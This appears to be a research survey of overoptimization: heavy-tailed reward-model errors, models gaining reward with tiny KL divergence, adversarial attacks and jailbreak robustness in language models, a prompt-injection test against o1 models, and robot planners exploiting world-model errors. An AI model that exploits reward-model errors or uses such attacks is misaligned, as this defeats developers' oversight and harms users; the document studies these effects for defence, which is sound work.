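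Their technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proves this for an option picked at random from those scoring above a threshold. The theorem assumes that errors are independent of true values, that true values have a finite mean, and that errors are *subexponential*, which roughly means that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The tail of the true values must also be lighter than the tail of the errors by more than a linear factor. Under these conditions, as the threshold rises, the average true value falls back to that of a random option.

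They also prove a converse. If errors are independent of true values and have tails lighter than any exponential, and true values have a finite mean but no upper limit, then average true value rises without limit as the threshold does.

Some readers objected to the word "catastrophic" for an outcome no worse than not choosing at all. Thomas and Kwa answered that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for a network completely losing an old skill while learning a new one. If error and true value are independent, the outcome cannot be worse than not choosing. For any given error, an option passes the threshold only if its true value is high enough, and discarding the lowest values cannot lower the average. This holds for every possible error, so it holds for all of them together.

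El-Mhamdi and Hoang measured the correlation between estimate and true value among options scoring above a threshold, for particular distributions of true values and errors. When true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow an exponential distribution, the average true value of these options rises with the threshold until it reaches a plateau, which is 0.99 if the errors average 0.01. With power-law errors, it rises almost to 1 and then falls back towards 0.5, the average for a random option. During the fall the correlation is negative, because a worse option needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law larger errors overshoot by more.

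If true values and errors both follow power laws, the effect of selecting harder depends on which has the heavier tail. When true values do, the correlation between predicted and true values among the top options approaches 1, and selecting harder keeps improving the result. This case may apply where a few options are worth vastly more than the rest. When errors have the heavier tail, selecting harder eventually does harm, but the harm can take a long time to appear. In one of their examples, the errors' standard deviation is 1/256 that of the true values, and harm begins only when selecting the top one in about four million.

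That example is a useful check on a rule of thumb they propose, which is to select a fraction of options no smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of the true values. Under this rule, a predictor with a correlation of 0.99 would be safe for selecting the top 14% of options, but no smaller fraction. The rule is about right when true values have an upper limit and errors follow a power law, but in that example it would stop the search at one option in 256.

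El-Mhamdi and Hoang had no proof for log-normal errors. In their computations, true value rose, fell, and then rose again to a new high, but they warn that the numbers may be unreliable. Thomas and Kwa's theorem covers log-normal errors, so even if true value does rise a second time, it must eventually return to the average.

### Errors that depend on true value

Both lines of work mostly assume that errors are independent of true values, which critics of Thomas and Kwa's post thought implausible. One critic gave the example of using smiling faces as a sign of happy people, which works well until a world contains more imitation faces than people. In that example, the size of the error depends on the kind of option.

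*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the reassuring result can fail when errors are not independent of true value. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1 and independent Gaussian errors have a standard deviation of 2. The option with the highest predicted value among a million is then worth about 2.2, and more search raises this without limit. Now suppose the predictor becomes perfect for every option worth less than −1 or more than 1, while the errors on the middling options stay the same. The option with the highest predicted value among a million is then almost always a middling one, worth at most 1, even though the predictor is more accurate.

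The predictor has improved, since no error has grown and many have vanished. But the highest-rated option among a million is now almost always a middling one with a large error, so it can't be worth more than 1 however long the search goes on. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting value as 0, while working through the tails gives 1, but the value stops rising either way. In the original version, errors raised the ratings of excellent options as often as those of middling ones, and the improvement removed the errors that helped the excellent ones.

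Search can even backfire when every score follows a bell curve. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers, where right answers have the higher average score but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. A few draws help, because right answers usually score higher. With many draws, the top score increasingly belongs to a wrong answer. The maxima of the two groups cross at roughly

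N = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's scores. If right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.25, the crossing comes at about 3,000 draws. A better scorer that halved both standard deviations would move it to about 80 trillion. So dependence can bring back the harm, but with light tails an even improvement in the scorer still buys far more search than it does under a power law.

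The worst case combines dependence with heavy tails, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that true value can then fall without limit, even if the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value. A developer who checked only the predictor's bias and variance, even separately for good and bad options, would miss the problem.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommendation program whose user gradually comes to like whatever the program shows. The measure used to choose among 100,000 settings of the program underestimated how quickly the user's tastes would shift. Across all settings, it had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The setting that scored highest on the measure gave a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. That loss is far greater than most people would expect from a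 correlation of 0.8, but they don't treat the simulation as strong evidence about real systems.

### Staying close to the original system

Developers who train language models against a reward model usually penalize KL divergence from the original model. They hope the reward model's scores are accurate for outputs close to the original's. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a trained model can have an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence.

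Under the cubic law, a model can raise its average score by producing outputs with enormous scores, but only rarely. With s = 1, one output in a billion normally scores above 1,000. A model that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves normally, raises its average score by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from its normal behavior. If it instead produces outputs that score above a million, once in every 100,000 outputs, it gains the same 15 with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. With Gaussian scores of standard deviation 1, an average gain of 15 would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

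This theorem doesn't require errors to be independent of true values. If true values are light-tailed, a model that stays so close to the original can hardly be better than it, so nearly all the added score is error. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors and true values are independent and both light-tailed, and true values have no upper limit, the true value of the best trained model instead rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

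The first result shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think score and divergence would more likely grow together under the usual penalty. They expect trouble if the developer instead fixes the divergence at a target, because a model with a very high average score would then gain more from making its rare errors bigger than from improving its ordinary answers.

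Best-of-N can't use this shortcut because it can only find an extreme output by drawing it. Under the cubic law, it needs about a billion draws to reach a score of 1,000. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers scores whose tails fall at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some θ above zero, which covers the milder heavy tail in the table but not a power law. It shows that the average score under best-of-N is at most about (ln N)^(1/θ) and concludes that the method avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. The bound limits the error the search can reach, but true value can still fall back to the average when θ is below 1.

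### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read) with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They then used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for the Llama texts were close to Gaussian, as were the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could point to a heavy tail.

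Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences, using the reward model's gradients to choose which tokens to change. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary outputs, but Llama would almost never produce it. A model that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from the original by 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average score. Nothing they found would let a model raise its score substantially while staying close to the original, as the theorem describes.

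These results are reassuring only about the small region they cover. Under the cubic law with s = 0.01, a sample of 16,000 has less than a 2% chance of containing any error above 1, so its scores would look Gaussian. Yet a search over ten billion options would select almost entirely for error. The gradient search went much further into the tail, but Kwa and colleagues note that there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences and that a stronger search might find heavier tails.

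They also measured scores, not errors. Measuring errors would require a separate estimate of each text's true quality. They argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors could produce such scores only if heavy tails in the true values cancelled them out. But the distribution of scores doesn't show whether errors are largest on bad answers.

That gap matters because true quality fell in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments on reward models, and independent light-tailed errors can't explain the fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors depend on true quality, but they also consider that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

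### Scores with an upper limit

Developers can also force scores into a fixed range, for example by passing them through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A bounded score has no heavy tail in the mathematical sense, so an optimizer can no longer exploit it by producing rare, enormous scores. Kwa and colleagues therefore list bounded rewards as one way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart.

Transforming the scores with a curve that always rises doesn't change an argmax choice, because it preserves the order of the options and the trap that scored highest before still does. Capping the scores does change the choice, because all the options above the cap tie and the chooser picks among them at random. This limits how hard the search can select. Under the cubic law with s = 0.01, a cap at 5 would mix the traps with the genuinely excellent options instead of ranking the traps first.

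A limit may also discard information that matters. Researchers who train programs to play Atari games often clip each change in score to between −1 and 1 without much harm. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading program trained on clipped profits would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) rescales rewards to between 0 and 1, so "tail" has a different meaning there. A tail is heavy when many responses score close to 1, and light when such responses are exponentially rare. The method estimates the tail's shape separately for each prompt and uses the estimate to set how strongly it favours the highest scores.

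## Adversarial examples: stronger attacks against larger models

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that a tiny change to a photograph can make an accurate image classifier confidently give the wrong label. An optimizer chooses the change to mislead the classifier, and a person may not notice it. Researchers call such images *adversarial examples*. Producing one means searching for an input where a learned model errs, so experiments that run stronger attacks on larger models test whether better predictors can withstand more search.

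### How small changes add up

A classifier scores each possible label and outputs the one with the highest score. An attack starts from an image that the classifier gets right and looks for the change that most increases the classifier's error, within a fixed limit. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as horses and trucks. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is a change of at most 8 in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack's search budget is the number of optimization steps.

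A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Suppose moving any one of them by the full 8 steps raises or lowers the score for "truck" by one point, depending on the direction. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel out and the score typically changes by about 55 points, the square root of 3,072. An optimizer that picks the right direction for every value raises the score by 3,072 points. Real classifiers are more complicated, but the calculation shows why they can cope with random noise and still fail under attack.

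The main defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the classifier during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report that each training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual with a ten-step attack. They report that the best earlier results on CIFAR-10 were close to 100% accuracy on ordinary images but only about 71% under attack.

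### Why larger networks might resist attacks

A network with about n parameters can usually fit n training examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting them smoothly takes about n × d parameters, where d is the number of dimensions in each input. They measure smoothness by the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest change in output per unit of change in the input. If it is small, no small change to an image can have a large effect. Suppose a network with p parameters fits the training data so closely that it has learned some of the random noise in the labels. Leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the noise, the theorem states that

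Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p).

When d is 3,072, a network with just enough parameters to fit the data has a constant of at least about 55. With 3,072 times as many parameters, the lower bound drops to 1.

The proof works by counting functions. When the number of dimensions d is large and the data are suitably spread out, such as evenly over a sphere, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. It is therefore unlikely to match random yes-or-no labels. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance of matching all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). Unless p is at least nd/L², the network almost certainly can't fit the labels with a function that smooth.

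Bubeck and Sellke also make a "highly speculative" estimate that a robust classifier for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. At the time, networks trained to resist attacks had between 100 million and 1 billion. The estimate depends heavily on d, the effective dimension of the data, which is far smaller than the pixel count because real photographs vary in relatively few ways. They assume that d is in the thousands but also cite an estimate of about 40. With that figure, the formula gives 560 million parameters, which some networks already had.

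The law of robustness gives a minimum network size, but a network that meets it may still be fragile. The law also concerns the training data, while users care about new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that a smooth network that has memorized noisy labels does well on slightly altered versions of its training examples, but its average error on new examples can't fall below the noise level. More data doesn't always help either. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) shows that if the number of examples grows faster than exponentially with the dimension, no function of any size can fit them all smoothly.

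The law may also apply to planners. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends it to data in which each sample depends on the previous one, such as the recordings used to train a robot's world model.

### What scaling did for image classifiers

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying their size, training method and amount of data. They fitted a curve to the best accuracy under attack at each level of training compute and found that this accuracy grew as compute to the power 0.01. Ten times as much compute would therefore raise it from 60% to only about 61.4%.

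That curve describes only the methods they tried. Their best model reached 60%, while the record was already 71%, and they couldn't fully reproduce a published result of 63.6% using the same settings. Accuracy rose faster with compute when they added artificially generated training images.

Bartoldson and colleagues took that approach much further. They measured how accuracy depended on network size and on the number and quality of generated images, then used the results to choose better training settings. Their best classifier, trained on 500 million images, reached 73.7% accuracy under attack. But they predicted that this accuracy would level off near 90% however much compute developers used. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

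Three members of the team and GPT-4 then examined the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best classifier, to check whether its answers were really errors. They judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and that some plainly showed a different one. One image of a horse, for example, had changed enough that people also called it something else. With those 727 images removed, the classifier's accuracy rose to 79.5%, compared with an estimated 96.5% for people. This was a small study by the researchers themselves, but it suggests that over a quarter of the apparent failures were not mistakes by the classifier.

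Scaling up adversarial training improved robustness on larger photographs. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvXL, a 2024 project that trained a classifier with about 1 billion parameters on about 5 billion examples. The classifier reached 71% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images, more than 10 points above earlier work, when attacks could change each colour value by at most 4 steps. The network was at least ten times smaller than Bubeck and Sellke's estimate, so the result doesn't test whether a network of that size would be robust.

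### Attack and defence in language models

These studies scaled up the defence while keeping the attack roughly fixed. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) scaled both in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They tested two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. In six tasks the models classified text, such as by deciding whether an email was spam, and in a seventh they had to refuse harmful requests. The attacks searched for a short string of text to add to the input, either by random trial or by optimization. An attack succeeded if the model answered correctly without the string and incorrectly with it.

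Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. On the refusal task, larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently more robust, which Howe and colleagues think is because these models had already had safety training.

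Attacks' success rate rose steadily with more attack compute, against models of every size, and fell steadily with adversarial training. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds took it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to bring the rate down to a given level, but more compute in total.

Howe and colleagues then measured how much compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time against models with different amounts of adversarial training. At every model size studied, doubling the compute used for adversarial training less than doubled the compute the attacker needed, so defence fell behind. But this relationship shifted in the defender's favour as models grew, and the researchers suggest that defence could eventually need less compute than attack.

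These two findings are compatible. Suppose attacking a small model takes compute equal to the square root of the defence compute, and attacking a large one takes ten times that amount. The table shows the resulting attack compute in arbitrary units.

| | Defence compute of 100 | Defence compute of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10 | 100 |
| Large model | 100 | 1,000 |

Along either row, a hundredfold increase in defence compute raises the compute needed for an attack only tenfold, which favours the attacker. Down either column, attacking the larger model takes ten times more compute for the same defence compute. If a defender moves from the small model at 100 to the large one at 10,000, both sides need a hundred times more compute, with the attacker's rising from 10 to 1,000. If the larger model increased the compute needed for an attack by more than a factor of ten, this move would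 favour the defender.

The forecast therefore depends on how far each increase in size shifts the curve, and on the shift continuing. The chart showing this shift covers only Pythia models on the spam task, and it counts only the compute spent on adversarial training, not the extra compute needed to train a larger model in the first place. Attacking a larger model takes more compute partly because every step of the attack has to run the model. Before adversarial training, larger Pythia models also took more steps to fool, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps.

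Defences also worked less well against unfamiliar attacks. Models trained against text added at the end of the input remained vulnerable to text added at the beginning, whatever their size. Larger models kept more of their resistance than smaller ones when the text was only moved slightly, to a point near the end.

### How much defence a larger model needs

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) uses data released by Howe and colleagues to measure how the compute needed for defence grows with model size. It is a single-author preprint, but Canale registered the method before looking at the results. The analysis covers eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. On the spam task, the defence compute needed to reduce attack success to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. The 95% interval for the exponent was 0.42 to 0.78.

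A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much defence compute. Its original training used about ten times as much compute, so defence fell from about 0.3% of original training compute at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest. Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49, though one of those results was too uncertain to classify.

The result depended on the attack used in training. No model trained against random strings reached the target against the optimized attack, which still succeeded at least 15% of the time. The exponent may also be too low, because the smallest model went through 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, which probably inflated the compute figures for small models. For the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the estimated exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

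The test attack always took 128 steps. Each step takes more compute on a larger model, so the attacker's compute per input rose roughly in proportion to N, faster than the defender's. Larger models took relatively less compute to defend against this fixed-length attack, but they might not keep that advantage if attackers also took more steps.

### Spending more compute on each answer

A language model can also use extra compute when it answers, by reasoning for longer. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether this makes attacks less successful, using OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without adversarial training. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a passage written by an attacker, who wanted it to answer "42" instead. As the models reasoned for longer, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero.

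The method worked best when the rules were clear. Attackers seeking harmful information could often word a request so that answering it didn't clearly break the rules, and longer reasoning didn't stop them. The method also helped less against altered images. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that the success rate of attacks on a version of o1 that accepts images fell only from 46% to 39%.

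McDonald and colleagues suspected that extra reasoning helps only if the model can already make sense of the altered input. They tested three models that answer questions about images, one with no adversarial training, one with light training and one with heavy training. The attacker altered an image so that the model would, for instance, describe a football as a cube. To add compute, the researchers included up to five copies of an instruction that contradicted the answer the attacker wanted. The table gives the average number of optimization steps the attack needed, first without the instruction and then with five copies. The limits are on the same scale from 0 to 255.

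| Adversarial training | Limit of 16 | Limit of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 / 7.0 | 6.2 / 7.4 |
| Light | 18.8 / 27.2 | 6.7 / 9.2 |
| Heavy | no success within 100 steps | 25.4 / 63.2 |

The instruction helped most when the model already had some resistance to changes of that size. The averages come from only 12 tests per setting, but other experiments showed the same pattern. Longer written reasoning produced clear gains on attacked images only in models that had received adversarial training, and more search protected KataGo only when the search reached positions that its network evaluated correctly.

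Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also protected smaller open models, but made models less robust when their intermediate steps were exposed to attackers.

A planner could use compute the same way, by checking each promising option more carefully instead of examining more options. The image results suggest that this would help little if the predictor can't assess the option at all.

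### How far the comparison with planning holds

An attack experiment deliberately keeps the correct label fixed. A horse with slightly altered colours is still a horse, so any rise in the score for "truck" is error. The ten plans in the earlier example were also equally good, but a planner's options usually differ in true value. A planner may therefore still choose good plans using a predictor that fails badly under attack.

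A planner also differs from an attacker because its designer controls the search, and can stop it early or restrict it to plans that resemble the training data. The results of Howe and colleagues favour the attacker when both sides double their compute, but a designer who doubles the compute spent on a predictor doesn't have to double the search as well.

But robot planners have produced adversarial plans with no attacker involved. The planner also has full access to its predictor, which outside attackers often lack. If the designer fixes one error and reruns the planner, the planner searches the corrected predictor from scratch.

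The comparison may understate the danger, because the attacks are limited to small changes and many planners aren't. In McDonald and colleagues' tests, raising the limit from 16 to 64 cut the steps needed against the lightly trained model from 27.2 to 9.2, even with the instruction repeated five times.

Smoothness also gives less protection farther from the training examples. Suppose a predictor is wrong by at most 1 point on those examples, and the predicted and true values each change by at most 2 points per unit of distance. At a distance r from the nearest example, the error can be as large as 1 + 4r points, which is 1.4 points at a distance of 0.1 and 41 at a distance of 10. A smooth predictor can therefore be safe against small changes to its training examples and still badly overrate a plan very different from all of them.

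A wider search can also find changes that alter what an image really shows. When McDonald and colleagues attacked the heavily trained model, the optimizer made the football look more like a cube, whereas it fooled the untrained model with patterns that looked like noise. Bartoldson and colleagues' attacks also produced images that people relabelled. If a planner's predictor were that robust, the easiest way to raise a plan's predicted value might be to improve the plan.

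So far, adversarial training has produced this effect more reliably than size has. McDonald and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, a 90-billion-parameter model that they had not trained to resist attacks. It labelled 63.5% of ordinary images correctly but only 27% of the attacked versions, and reasoning for longer raised its accuracy on the attacked images by just half a percentage point.

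## More search against a fixed world model

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a program to play a video game inside a neural network's imitation of that game. The program found tricks that worked in the imitation but not in the real game. To isolate the effect of search, later studies kept a robot's world model fixed and gave the planner more search. The plans got worse in some studies, stopped improving in others, and got much better in a few.

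### An agent trained inside its own model

The game in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) puts the player in a room with monsters that shoot fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained a network on these games to predict the next frame, and whether the player dies, from the game so far and the player's move. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned game, using an evolutionary algorithm that favours the versions that survive longest.

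In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting. In some games it could also make a fireball vanish as it formed. Neither trick works in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as "playing the model, not the game". The controller could also read the network's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the learned game more random. Their network gives probabilities for many possible next frames and picks one at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. If a trick needs ten particular frames in a row and each appears 90% of the time, the trick works only 35% of the time, so evolution favours ways of playing that work across many different outcomes. The table gives the controller's average score at each temperature.

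| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, and the best entry on a public leaderboard scored 820. At the two lowest temperatures, the controller had almost perfect scores in the learned game but did slightly worse than random play in the real one. At a temperature of 1.15, it did better in the real game than in the learned one. Higher temperatures made the learned game too random to learn from, and finding the best temperature required testing in the real game.

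At the lowest temperature, the monsters never shot no matter what the controller did, so almost any way of playing would have scored perfectly. The controller didn't need to find a clever exploit. The experiment also varied the model rather than the amount of search, so it doesn't show how the damage grows with the search budget.

### How the cross-entropy method searches

Many recent robot planners use a *latent world model*. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates how the list will change after each action. The encoder also turns a user-supplied image of the goal into a list. The *predicted cost* of a plan is the squared distance between the predicted final list and the goal list. The *true cost* is the squared distance between the goal list and the list for the camera image taken after the robot carries out the plan. Lower costs are better,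 so optimism here is the true cost minus the predicted cost.

The most common way to search for a low predicted cost is the *cross-entropy method* (CEM). Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied a standard version that works as follows:

1. Draw 300 action sequences at random from a Gaussian.
2. Run each sequence through the world model and calculate its predicted cost.
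3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Fit a new Gaussian to those 30, using their average and their spread.
5. Repeat from the first step with the new Gaussian, for 30 iterations in total, and return the average of the last Gaussian as the plan.

CEM scores 9,000 plans in total, narrowing its search around those that scored best. If the predicted cost falls steadily in one direction, keeping the best 30 of 300 plans moves the average about 1.75 standard deviations in that direction and cuts the spread there to about 41% of what it was. By the fourth iteration, that spread is about 7% of its starting size. Later iterations therefore compare increasingly similar plans, and small errors in the predicted costs can decide which ones CEM keeps.

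The search can still converge on unfamiliar plans. Pham and Bera (2026) point out in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* that minimizing the predicted cost does nothing to keep the actions or the predicted states close to the training data.

### Good plans lost in longer searches

Tian and colleagues found overoptimization when they varied only the length of the search. Instead of running only the final plan, as planners normally do, they ran the plan that CEM would have returned after each iteration, always from the same starting state. In their main example, Wall, an agent has to go through a door to reach a goal in another room. With a published world model called DINO-WM, success on 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, while the true cost began to rise after iteration 11.

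Success fell less on two tasks with another model, LeWM. It dropped from a peak of 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

Tian and colleagues define a planner's *adversarial rate* as the share of problems its final plan fails, out of those that the plan from at least one iteration solves. On Wall, some iteration solved 122 of the 148 problems, but the final plan failed 64 of those, a rate of 52%. They tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, a planner that averages all its sampled sequences and gives more weight to those with lower predicted costs.

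| World model and task | Adversarial rate with CEM | With MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 52% | 68% |
| LeWM, Reacher | 47% | not tested |
| LeWM, Cube | 16% | 17% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 14% | 32% |
| LeWM, Push-T | 8% | not tested |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | 7% | 7% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | 6% | not tested |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | 0% | not tested |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | 0% | not tested |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The same planner's losses could differ widely between tasks. With DINO-WM, CEM lost half of its solved problems on Wall but none on PointMaze, where it moves a ball through a maze.

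The adversarial rate makes the decline look larger than the success rate does, because under it the planner gets up to 30 chances to solve each problem. Some plans may succeed by luck at one iteration and fail at the next. On Cube, the final plan failed on 25 problems that an earlier plan had solved, but overall success was only eight or nine problems below its peak because other problems had been solved in the meantime.

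Tian and colleagues also measured how the predictions became less useful during the search. They ran 50 candidate plans from a single iteration and compared differences in predicted cost with differences in true cost. On Wall, 85% of a predicted difference was real at iteration 10, but only 44% at iteration 20. In the earlier example of varied plans with Gaussian errors, this share stayed at 80% however many plans the chooser examined. With CEM it fell, so later iterations increasingly selected for error.

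### The cause of the failures on Wall

The worst failures came from a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. DINO-WM learned both patterns, so it predicted that an action would change the agent's position by half the true amount. CEM exploited the error by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, presumably because those data contained the same mistake.

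When Tian and colleagues trained the model further on corrected positions, success after 30 iterations rose from 39% to 82%, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. In a smaller test, the same amount of extra training on the original labels raised success to only 42%. The collapse on Wall is therefore stronger evidence about the effect of one large, systematic error than about long searches in general. But the study reports no such error behind LeWM's losses on Reacher and Cube.

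The model's own outputs did not show which plans would fail. On problems that CEM had already solved, Tian and colleagues tested how well various scores separated later plans that still worked from those that didn't, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is a random guess. Predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, and measures of how unusual the predicted states looked scored at most 0.63. The planner had chosen all these plans because their predicted endings resembled the goal, so the bad ones looked as normal as the good ones.

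Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success on Wall from 39% to 52%, but lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom. Without the limit, only 3% of the actions on Cube were out of range. Most of the bad plans there combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues propose a *round-trip check*, which compares a plan's actions with the states the model predicts for it. They train a small network to estimate the robot's action from two consecutive states. For example, if a plan tells the robot to move 10 units to the right, but the predicted states look like those before and after a 4-unit move in the training data, the check adds a penalty for the mismatch to the plan's cost. This makes CEM less likely to keep the plan.

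The models in the study predict one state for every five actions, so the check can't recover each action separately. Moving right and then left can lead to the same place as moving left and then right. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom, it predicted the sums almost perfectly, while a version that predicted each action separately did no better than guessing the average.

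With the check, success after 30 iterations rose from 39% to 76% on Wall, from 64% to 79% on Cube and from 77% to 81% on TwoRoom. Planning took at most 3.1% longer. Success on Wall was 61% with a common remedy, penalizing plans on which several predictors disagree, and 56% when CEM was stopped at its best iteration. No single stopping point could do much better, because CEM lost the working plans for different problems at different times.

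Even with the check, success on Wall fell from 76% to 65% when Tian and colleagues doubled the search to 60 iterations. Success on Cube and TwoRoom changed little. The check also didn't significantly improve success on the six combinations that had rarely lost good plans. On Push-T with JEPA-WM, success dropped from 67% to 52%.

### Searching by gradient

CEM uses only the model's scores, but some planners take gradient steps that adjust all the actions at once to lower the predicted cost. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on PointMaze using the same DINO-WM model. With gradient search, the predicted distance to the goal fell while the true distance did not. With CEM, both distances fell and the gap between them stayed close to zero.

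Agrawal and colleagues suggest two reasons: gradient search may more easily reach states unlike the training data, and it may get stuck at plans that score higher than nearby plans only because of the model's errors. Training a world model to predict the next state correctly doesn't guarantee that its gradients are reliable.

A model can be accurate and still have misleading gradients. Suppose a planner is minimizing a penalty whose true value falls by 1 point for each unit an action increases. The model's error is a ripple that never exceeds 0.1 points but repeats about every 0.06 units. For two plans a whole unit apart, the errors can change the predicted difference by at most 0.2 points, so the model still ranks them correctly. But the ripple's slope reaches 10 points per unit, ten times the true slope. A gradient planner taking small steps would follow the ripple into the nearest dip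 and stop.

Such a ripple would have little effect on CEM while its samples were spread over a unit or more, because each sample lands at a different point on the ripple. CEM has no such protection against an error that affects a whole region of plans the same way, like the one caused by the wrong positions on Wall. That could explain why CEM did so well on PointMaze and so badly on Wall.

### Ranking plans and improving them

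Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, tested a gradient planner that steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. At 720 points in the maze runs, they ran the planner's choice after 0, 10, 30 and 90 gradient steps. The true error, measured as distance from the goal in the model's representation, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. Optimism nearly doubled over the full search, from 8.6 to 16.7. Between steps 10 and 90, the forecast improved but the true error did not.

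They then tested whether the same model could still tell good plans from bad ones. At each of 300 states, they ran eight plans from each of three sources: gradient search, recorded action sequences that began in similar states, and a *proposal network* that had learned from recorded data to suggest actions for reaching a given goal. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if the model orders the eight plans perfectly and 0 if its order is unrelated to the results.

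| Source of plans | Rank correlation | How often the model picked the best of eight | True error of its pick | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposal network | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

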